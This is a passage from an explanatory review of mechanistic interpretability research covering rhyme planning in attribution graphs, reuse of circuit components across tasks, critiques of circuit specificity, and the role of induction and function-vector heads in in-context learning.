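The team tested whether these features affected the poem. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated a "green" feature from another poem, the line ended in "green". They also tried steering at each other token of the prompt, but only steering at the newline changed the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in that word 70 per cent of the time. In one published example, activating "rabbit" produced a line ending in "timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as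 the word.

The team also tested whether the rhyme stored in advance affects how the model writes the rest of the line. They made another graph for the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features contributed to this word too, through features that are active before comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording so that the line could end in "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues note that Haiku's strategy of working back from a goal is sometimes called "backward chaining". The researchers also worked backward, starting from the finished word, but they could have done that even if Haiku had improvised.

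### When evidence can overturn a schema

The transcoder learned its features from general text, before anyone had a theory about this poem, and the graph included features at every token of the prompt. The "rabbit" features could therefore appear at the newline even if the researchers did not suspect planning. Searching for an improvisation circuit did not destroy the evidence against it, whereas the biochemists' search for X tended to destroy the proton gradient. The planning and improvisation hypotheses also predicted different locations for the important features, so the team could tell which one was wrong.

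The account of what the researchers expected relies on their own recollection, but both the paper and Anthropic's summary report that the expectation was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say many of their results surprised them, but acknowledge that they did not register their predictions in advance or make a blinded comparison. They use this experience to argue for methods that start with few assumptions, because guessing the right hypothesis may be harder than testing it.

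Earlier researchers had already reported planning in language models and other sequence models, and the team had it in mind as the alternative to improvisation. The evidence led them to replace one familiar explanation with another. It is less clear that the method would reveal a mechanism they had no concept of, since they would still need to recognise and label its features.

The method is also better at revealing a plan than at ruling one out. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems. Haiku may not have planned the others, or the transcoder may have lacked the necessary features. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a similar problem in smaller models. The transcoders for those models had distinct features for groups of rhyming words but not for types in computer code or for cooking, so the method for locating planning could be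 applied only to rhyme. If Lindsey and colleagues had found no features for planned words in any poem, they might have kept their original hypothesis.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. An experienced researcher could usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, not counting further tests.

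Error nodes are one reason attribution graphs can fail. They contribute to later features, but researchers cannot interpret them or trace what caused them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what triggered the refusal.

Freezing attention causes a different gap, because the graph shows the information an attention head moves but not why the head attended to that position. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(b)" but did not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team had to investigate further to find three features that seem to mark correct answers. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* also held attention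 fixed, so they could not reveal effects that depend on changing it.

The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. For example, Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model answered, researchers may need to know why those features were off. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

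Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps of a mechanism. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder with separate features for each layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in sequence, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it doesn't show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, as the longer one does. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph omits a real part of the mechanism.

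### Tools and extensions in 2026

More researchers can now make attribution graphs. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building the graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues suggested explaining an attention score through pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*, a later paper cited by *CLT-Forge*, takes up the same problem. Tracing attention has not become standard, however. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that take both images and text, but still freezes attention and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

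*DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to models that generate images. The median correlation between the graphs and the effects of ablation was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The method can therefore work on quite different networks, although the graphs remain approximate. Each graph took an average of 46 minutes to produce on a high-end processor for one model and 23 minutes for another. According to Barez and colleagues, the method's limitations include incomplete coverage of the mechanism and the need to prune or cluster the graphs before people can understand them.

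### Testing the rhyme result on other models

Evidence from other models suggests that rhyme planning is less general than the Haiku example might imply. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Hanna and Ameisen, used transcoder circuits to study couplets. They report that the model starts the second line "with little planning". About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of the line make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. This leaves some room for planning, but later than in Haiku. Ameisen also led *Circuit Tracing*, so the study is not fully independent.

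*Where's the Plan?* (2026) notes that even if researchers can decode the coming rhyme from the model's activity at some position, the model may not use the information there. To show that it does, they must patch in activity from a run with a different rhyme and see whether the new line changes to match.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran tests of this kind on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Across seven combinations of model and transcoder, steering was effective at only one position, at or next to the end of a prompt that stopped just before the rhyme. Steering made the new word likely enough to change the text in only two combinations. Random features also had their greatest effect near the end, though it was much weaker. A single effective position is therefore weak evidence of planning unless it comes well before the rhyming word.

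Jacopin also steered the newline and let the models write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word became the first word in 703 and left the rhyme unchanged. Another test used no transcoders and instead replaced the entire residual stream at the newline with the stream from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and in 4 without it.

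The last test is the most informative because it would have moved any plan stored at the newline, even one that no known feature represented. The small models may instead find the rhyme later by attending back to the earlier line. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation because Haiku is much larger. Jacopin's study also found features by the words they promote, without using attribution graphs. Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the original experiment from start to finish.

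The plan that Lindsey and colleagues found at the newline contradicted their expectations. Eighteen months later, Jacopin used it as a schema and tried to instantiate it in other models, but the newline did not play the same role there.

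## Reusing known components: from indirect objects to coloured objects

Jacopin looked for a known mechanism in new models and mostly failed to find it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, had more success looking for the parts of a known circuit in a new task. They were responding to a common criticism of circuit research, that if a language model used a different circuit for every task, the full collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

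Merullo and colleagues started from the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. Their new task was Coloured Objects, which they knew from previous work. It lists three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks for the colour of one of them. The two tasks have little in common as language, but in both the model has to pick one word from a few earlier candidates and copy it. Merullo and colleagues had noticed this similarity and guessed that the model would use similar steps for both tasks, and perhaps the same attention heads.

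This is the clearest case of modular subassembly in circuit research, because the hypothesis consisted of parts whose functions others had already worked out. It could also be called schema instantiation, since the indirect object circuit covers the whole route from prompt to answer, but modules make it easier to describe how the researchers kept most of the parts and replaced a few.

### Swapping one module for another

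GPT-2 small is poor at Coloured Objects, so Merullo and colleagues used the larger GPT-2 Medium and first checked that it also had the indirect object circuit. It had all the same types of head, but its one active negative head, 19.1, worked differently. This head attends to the repeated name and lowers the score of the wrong answer, whereas the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name. Head 19.1 was the most important head for the logit difference.

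They then traced the Coloured Objects circuit back from the answer with path patching. In the order in which the model runs them, the steps are:

1. Duplicate token and induction heads connect "pencil" in the question with its first mention.
2. Content gatherer heads carry information about the object in question to the last position.
3. Mover heads use this information to attend to a colour, and copy it to the output.

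The researchers tested the content gatherers, which were new, by stopping them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about what the model would get by guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

The two circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25, or 78 per cent. This ratio is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. Of the other seven heads, three inhibition heads and the negative mover belong only to the indirect object circuit, and three content gatherers belong only to Coloured Objects. Inhibition heads steer the mover heads' attention away from certain positions, whereas content gatherers direct it to the relevant ones.

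Merullo and colleagues also traced two other circuits in GPT-2 Medium for comparison. The circuit for the greater-than task, in which the model must complete a year with a later one, relies mainly on MLP blocks. Only three of its 18 components also appear in the indirect object circuit, and four appear in the Coloured Objects circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital has 16 components, four of which appear in both the indirect object and Coloured Objects circuits. All four are mover heads, as the researchers had predicted from earlier work suggesting that the model copies the capital from information stored at the country's name. These overlaps of 17% to 25% are much smaller than the 78% between the indirect object and Coloured Objects circuits, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the lower ones are shares of a single circuit's components and include MLP blocks.

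The original guess saved little experimental work, since the researchers still patched backwards from the output on the new task, as Wang and colleagues had done. It helped more with interpretation, because they could recognise most of the heads they found and had a reason to ask what the missing ones were doing.

### Repairing the circuit

GPT-2 Medium always answered Coloured Objects with one of the three colours on the table, but chose the right one only about half the time. In the indirect object task, inhibition heads prevent this kind of error. Merullo and colleagues found that these heads were also active in Coloured Objects, but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. The negative mover attended mostly to the first word of the prompt, as heads often seem to do when they are inactive.

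The researchers forced all four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the three inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1 per cent.

Finding the same heads in two circuits shows that those heads matter to both tasks, but they could matter for different reasons. The repair tested whether inhibition heads do the same job in both tasks. If they do, making them attend to a colour should make the mover heads attend to it less. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours did fall, by an average of 8.7 per cent, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 per cent and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The repair did not alter the mover heads directly, and the prediction could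 easily have failed.

The jump in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Pointing the heads at the wrong colours required knowing which colours were wrong, which gives away the answer. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so aiming it at the wrong colours would help whether or not the rest of the circuit worked as proposed. The repair also shows only what the connection between inhibition and mover heads can do, since GPT-2 Medium doesn't use it properly in this task. Jagendorf and Uribe's experiment with an artificial proton gradient had a similar limitation.

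Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model cannot make the repair itself because the information about which object to look for arrives too late. The content gatherers are mostly in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13.

### Components that every task needs

A high overlap could also arise because some components are necessary for almost every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They argue that a good circuit should be consistent, with mostly the same parts recurring across examples of a task. It should also be specific, so that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

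Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of a set of school science questions. They tested five models: two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's components by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and again with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

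They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit. For specificity, they ablated each circuit and calculated, for each task A,

gap = (drop on A without A's own circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

where "drop" is the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Suppose removing the addition circuit costs 60 points on addition, and removing the other tasks' circuits costs 58 on average. The gap is then only 2 points, and the addition circuit reveals very little about addition in particular.

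They ran everything with two ways of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP:

| Parts of the circuit | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific. They would still have passed a standard ablation test, since for most tasks removing the circuit did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type. Circuits made of neurons were more specific, in that removing one hurt its own task far more than removing another task's circuit did, but very few neurons recurred from example to example.

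Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks, which made up 14 of the 17 components that belonged to all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B. The other three were attention heads. One mostly attended to the token at the start of the text, which is another way for a head to be idle. Another attended to whatever the task was about, such as the digits in addition and the names in the indirect object task. This head could be a general-purpose module, but Li and Subramani did not test what it does with the information.

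Some overlap was unavoidable in Gemma 2 2B, which has only 26 MLP blocks. A 10 per cent circuit contains about 24 components, almost all of them MLP blocks, and any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22. This does not explain the result for Llama and Qwen, where circuits for different tasks overlapped much less but the gap under EAP-IG was still close to zero.

Biochemists faced the same ambiguity with dinitrophenol. This poison disrupts many processes in a cell by cutting off phosphate energy, but that doesn't show that they all share a mechanism.

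### Two methods, two circuits

The choice of method also mattered more than one would hope. EAP-IG and RelP both refine attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, while RelP calculates it treating some parts of the model, such as its attention patterns, as fixed.

For the same task and model, the two methods' component circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Switching methods therefore changed the circuit more, on average, than keeping EAP-IG and switching tasks. The overlap between two circuits means little unless the same method produced both, and even then it partly reflects which components the method tends to select. Li and Subramani's main contrast between components and neurons held under both methods, and also when they ablated by substituting average activity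 instead of zeros.

Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features, a possible compromise between whole components and neurons, in one model, Gemma 2 2B. The feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only somewhat more consistent. They did not test cross-layer transcoders, whose features Anthropic's researchers use for attribution graphs, and no model in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters.

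On the indirect object task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing the most important features for each individual example made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change between sentences. Averaging over examples can hide this variation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that the usual workflow returns one circuit per task without ever checking whether the model handles all the examples in the same way.

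### How much of the earlier result survives

Li and Subramani criticize Merullo and colleagues, among others, for treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, because the components may simply be necessary for every task. The inference is still common. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, calls overlap between tasks "established evidence of shared computation" in transformers.

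This is a fair criticism of the 78 per cent figure. Comparing the figure with chance doesn't help much, because heads that every task needs would also make the overlap larger than chance, which is only about two heads for two random sets of just under 30 from GPT-2 Medium's 384. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for heads that sycophancy and lying share, tests its overlaps against chance and then requires further evidence before it counts a head as shared.

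The criticism weakens the rest of the paper less. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads in their main comparison, whereas most of the shared core that Li and Subramani examined consisted of MLP blocks. The greater-than circuit's low overlap also shows that GPT-2 Medium does not need the shared heads for everything it does. The repair did not depend on counting components. Li and Subramani did not repeat it or study GPT-2 Medium, so their results neither support nor weaken it.

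Low specificity is consistent with modular subassembly, which assumes that mechanisms share parts. Li and Subramani suggest that reuse could help models generalise to new tasks. But their ablations cannot distinguish a reusable module from general infrastructure. To tell them apart, researchers have to check what the part does in each task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that instructions and worked examples for a given task recruit 73 per cent of the same heads on average, and then checked that those heads also produce the same outputs. It notes, however, that a head used in two different tasks often produces different outputs in each.

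### Storing circuits for later searches

If circuits recur, researchers could save time by storing one and starting the next search from it. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) propose this for knowledge editing, which is changing a fact a model has learned without retraining the model from scratch. Their method finds the circuit the model uses to reason with a fact and adjusts only that circuit's weights. Each new fact needs a new circuit, so they suggest caching a few representative circuits as starting points and refining them where necessary.

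Zhao and colleagues support the idea with 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large, comparing all 19,900 pairs. The circuits overlapped much more than random sets of the same size. However, they left caching to future work and did not measure any saving. Random sets are also a weak baseline, given how much Li and Subramani's circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped.

A more useful test would be to edit one fact using the circuit for another. The nearest experiment in the paper compared a fact's own circuit with the same number of random connections. Across 1,000 cases, editing along the circuit gave 67.7 per cent accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions, compared with 15.1 per cent for the random connections. This shows that the choice of connections matters, but not how well a borrowed circuit would do. Reusing a circuit might also save little time, since their search already estimates every connection's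 importance from a few gradient calculations, though they say even this may be too slow for real-time editing of very large models.

*MechRL* (2026) reuses a learned search procedure instead of a particular component or circuit. It describes circuit discovery as automated but not "amortised", because existing programs start from scratch for every behaviour. It trains an agent by trial and error to remove connections from a model's computation graph. A single agent found faithful circuits for the twelve behaviours it was trained on, and generalised to new behaviours without a separate search for each. Briefly training it further on a new behaviour gave much smaller circuits than training a new agent.

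### Does training copy and edit?

Darden justifies modular subassembly in biology by noting that evolution often works by "copy and edit". For example, a gene may duplicate, and one copy can then change while the other keeps its original function. The two proteins often remain similar, so understanding one helps a biologist understand the other. Biologists can often recognise that the proteins are related by comparing their sequences.

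Ordinary training has no comparable step. It repeatedly makes small adjustments to all of a network's weights to reduce its errors, and never copies a head and then modifies the copy. Two mover heads in the same model therefore have no common ancestor, and a researcher can't assume that they resemble each other beyond doing the same job. If modules recur in neural networks, something other than duplication must explain it.

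The most likely reason is that every task runs on the same weights. Once a model has heads that copy words, any task that requires copying can use them, and training would only have to adjust the components that control where they attend, without duplicating the heads themselves. This fits GPT-2 Medium well, where the attention of the same mover heads is controlled by inhibition heads in one task and by content gatherers in the other.

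For this to happen, the general-purpose heads should appear early. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that in three models with about a billion parameters, induction heads and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of the training text. Later circuits could have built on them, but the timing alone does not show that they did. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B, a model of similar size, through training and found that consistency within each task was highest early on and then declined. This result is hard to interpret, partly because the model performed near chance on most of the tasks until late in training.

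The argument from shared weights applies only within a single model. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium both have an indirect object circuit, although neither model developed from the other. Presumably, similar designs, data and training goals led to similar solutions, much as squid and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately. A circuit's roles are therefore more likely than its details to recur in another model, and the negative movers did differ between these two. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* gives less reason to expect transfer between model families. If the differences it found persist at larger sizes, a circuit from one company's model would not transfer to another's, though broader regularities might, such as building on previous-token heads.

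Larger models may also share fewer heads between tasks. In a preliminary check of the heads that write the answer, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important for each of their two tasks. The two sets had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in the larger GPT-2 XL. Yet of the ten important heads for indirect objects in GPT-2 XL, four acted as mover heads in both tasks and one as a negative mover. A larger model may have enough heads to use different ones for similar jobs. If so, researchers can still reuse their knowledge of types of head, as Darden's strategy allows, but not a list of particular heads.

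Fine-tuning comes closest to how evolution works, because a developer copies all the weights of a trained model and then trains the copy further. The case for reusing known circuits may be even stronger here than in biology, since researchers often have both the original and the copy and can compare them weight by weight.

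## Induction heads as a schema for in-context learning

Induction heads have already appeared as parts of the indirect object and Coloured Objects circuits. On simpler text, such as a repeated phrase, an induction head and one other head can form the complete path from input to output, so the pattern also works as a schema. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "the prototypical circuit". Researchers have used it to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without any change to its weights.

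### Matching, retrieving and copying

Suppose a model reads the tokens A B C A B, an example that Barez and colleagues use. The next token is probably C, because C followed B the first time. Two attention heads in different layers can work this out:

1. At C, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the B before it and adds the information "comes after B" to the residual stream.
2. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions coming after a B.
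3. The key at C contains the information from the first step, so the induction head attends to C.
4. The induction head copies C into the stream at the last position, which raises the logit of C.

The pair needs two layers, because the induction head has to read what the previous-token head wrote. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) adds a step in which the induction head takes its query, key and value from the right parts of the stream. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens A, B and C are, so it works even on random sequences that the model has never seen.

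With the details removed, the schema is:

match the current context with an earlier one → retrieve what followed → copy it to the output

It leaves open what counts as a match, what the head retrieves, and in what form this reaches the output.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, did much of this abstraction. The same group had discovered induction heads in two-layer models without MLP blocks, where they could follow the mechanism through the weights. This was too complicated in larger models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that came next last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). For a sequence of s tokens that appears twice, researchers usually measure prefix matching as

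score = average over i of A(s + i → i + 1)

where A(s + i → i + 1) is the attention weight from the second copy of token i to the token that followed its first copy. A head can satisfy this definition without working as the original pair does, and Olsson and colleagues treated that as a separate question.

They also proposed that some heads do a "fuzzy" version, matching tokens that are similar but not identical. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can match softly. With large attention weights, the circuit counts only what followed exact matches, while with smaller ones it also uses evidence from shorter matches.

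### Heads that copy whole words

A head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) kept the schema but changed the copied unit from a token to a whole word. They reasoned that a head carrying a whole word should make the word's later tokens more likely, as well as the next one.

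For example, one model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers wrote a prompt with some random tokens, "waxwing", and the same random tokens again followed by "w". In a second prompt they replaced the first half with other random tokens, leaving nothing to copy. They then patched each head's output from the first prompt into the second at the position just before the final "w", and measured the effect on the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead:

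concept-copying score = average over words of [P(second token, head patched) − P(second token, unpatched)]

A similar test on the next random token identified ordinary token induction heads. In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two tests picked out mostly different heads. The largest effects on later tokens were at least three times smaller when the tokens were random than when they formed a word, so the concept heads were not just copying several tokens at once. The concept heads also tended to attend to the last token of a word, where earlier studies had found that models store the word's meaning.

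The strongest evidence comes from ablating each kind of head. In Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads impaired translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense, while ablating token heads impaired only the copying. With the top 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

In another test, they took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for a different word. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". These heads therefore retrieve something closer to a word's meaning than to its spelling.

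Feucht and colleagues compare their two kinds of head with the two routes that psychologists propose for reading, one through spelling and sound and one directly to meaning. A patient who had lost the first route read "canary" as "parrot". Dunbar found that biologists used distant analogies like this one mainly for explanation, and the paper doesn't show whether the analogy inspired the search or came later. The influence of earlier work on induction heads is clearer, since the two tests differ only in what the head has to copy.

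### Heads that work with symbols

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) say in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* that induction heads inspired their hypothesis, which is unusually good historical evidence of schema instantiation. They studied how Llama3-70B completes patterns of arbitrary words that follow either an ABA or an ABB rule. In "cup dog cup, tree pen tree, lamp fish", for example, the rule is ABA and the answer is "lamp". After two examples, the model was right 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary token matching cannot solve this because "lamp" and "fish" do not appear in the earlier examples.

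The team proposed that the model first converts tokens into variables and then performs induction on the variables. Their hypothesis has three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads label each token A or B, according to which other tokens it matches.
2. Symbolic induction heads predict the next variable from the earlier examples.
3. Retrieval heads find the token that the variable stands for in the current example.

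They took the first stage from the abstractor, a transformer variant designed for reasoning about relations. They therefore constructed the hypothesis partly by modular subassembly.

From the schema, they predicted that symbolic induction heads would act at the final position, attend to the last item of each earlier example, and output a variable. To find heads that carry variables, they compared prompts such as "cup dog cup", which follows the rule ABA, and "dog cup cup", which follows ABB. Both end with "cup", but it is A in the first and B in the second. If patching a head's output from one prompt into the other moves the model toward the other rule's answer, the output must contain information about the role.

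The heads they found attended to the predicted positions. Their outputs were similar mainly when the variable was the same, although they kept some information about the particular token. Ablating heads from any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to nearly zero, whereas ablating low-scoring heads in the same layers did so only when almost all heads were removed. Symbolic induction scores correlated at only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores, so the two kinds of induction mostly use different heads, although they share a schema.

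The schema doesn't fit every model that solves this kind of task. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. These models developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. They stored the two candidate answers in separate subspaces of the residual stream and rotated them according to the rule so that later layers read out the right one.

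Li and Webb's main test swaps the average representations of the A and B roles and counts how often the answer flips. Even MLP networks, which have no attention heads, passed it. The test can therefore show that a network uses information about roles, but not that induction heads process it. Webb also worked on the Llama study, so the two papers are a good example of researchers testing the limits of their own schema.

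*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes another variant, deduction heads, in the small tree-climbing model whose algorithm is also called backward chaining.

### The claim about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain much more than copying. They proposed that induction heads, including fuzzy ones, might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training, ablated heads more than 50,000 times, and gave six arguments:

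- Induction heads form early in training, during a short period in which in-context learning also improves sharply.
- Changing the architecture so that the heads form at a different time shifts this improvement to match.
- Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
- Some heads that meet the narrow definition also do more abstract kinds of pattern completion.
- The mechanism in small models could plausibly be adapted for these more general tasks.
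- Many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, which suggests that the mechanism stays the same.

They graded their best evidence for each part of the claim:

| Claim | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
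| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, Olsson and colleagues claimed only medium-strength correlational evidence and warned that something else might explain the correlation. Later summaries were often less careful. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) says that researchers believe induction heads are critical for in-context learning. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) says that Olsson and colleagues argue the heads are the primary mechanism, but doesn't mention how they graded the strength of their evidence.

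Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, since a model that learns from context should predict later tokens better. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and then a new question. Olsson and colleagues knew about both uses and chose the first because it was more general and did not depend on a choice of tasks.

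### Function-vector heads

In few-shot learning, some heads produce a representation of the task, called a function vector. If researchers extract one from prompts that show antonyms and add it to a prompt without examples, the model may start giving antonyms. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the heads that produce these vectors with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

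To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts:

function-vector score = f(shuffled prompt, head replaced) − f(shuffled prompt)

where f is the model's output for the correct answer. For induction heads they used the prefix-matching score.

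In seven models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the remaining models the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But function-vector heads usually ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on function vectors. Ablating many induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that represent the task.

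Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of heads, ranked by either induction score or function-vector score, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. They then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2 per cent of the other kind of head. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating either kind had a similar effect.

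The ranking reversed when Yin and Steinhardt used the comparison between the 50th and 500th tokens. Induction heads mattered more in models with more than 345 million parameters, though their advantage shrank as models grew. Much of the dispute therefore came from using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities.

Yin and Steinhardt also explain why earlier ablations seemed to show that induction heads matter even on few-shot tasks. Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, for example, had found that ablating the top induction heads significantly reduced performance. Such experiments did not separate induction heads from those that also produce function vectors.

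However, the comparison slightly favoured function-vector heads on few-shot tasks, because the function-vector score measures a head's causal effect on such tasks, while the induction score only measures where a head attends in random text. Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads on different tasks from the ones they used for testing, which prevents the most obvious circularity but doesn't remove this advantage.

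Feucht and colleagues' translation experiments suggest that the two kinds of head may be hard to rank. When they patched the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the original word but wrote it in English. Patching concept heads had changed the word but not the language. A translation needs both the right word and the right language, so it may not make sense to ask which kind of head is responsible for it.

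### Do induction heads come first?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had first scored high on induction, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

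One explanation is that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism and then becomes less important. Another is that the changing heads implement both mechanisms, and score lower on induction because their attention is divided. Yin and Steinhardt think the second explains less, because function-vector heads with low induction scores still mattered a great deal. But the first does not account for the heads that never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still develop.

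Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar experiment. They trained a model with a billion parameters in the usual way and another with a method called Hapax. Under Hapax, if "Harry Potter" has already occurred in a text, predicting "Potter" after "Harry" a second time does not count toward training. This excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens and removed most of the reward for copying.

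By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random did not have this effect. After 5,000 steps, a model trained that way repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for Hapax.

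The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks where the answer normally has to come from outside the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing". For some tasks there are few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. They therefore ran the test again without any examples that shared the right answer:

| Test | Ordinary training | Hapax |
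|---|---|---|
| Usual examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Examples with the right answer removed | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The Hapax model kept its ability to learn from examples and did better when copying could not help. Function-vector heads also developed and remained important. The sharp rise of induction heads is therefore not necessary for this kind of few-shot learning. A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea could still be right, since Hapax did not remove prefix matching completely. Accuracy was low for both models, and the main comparison used one training run of each. However, a larger pair with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

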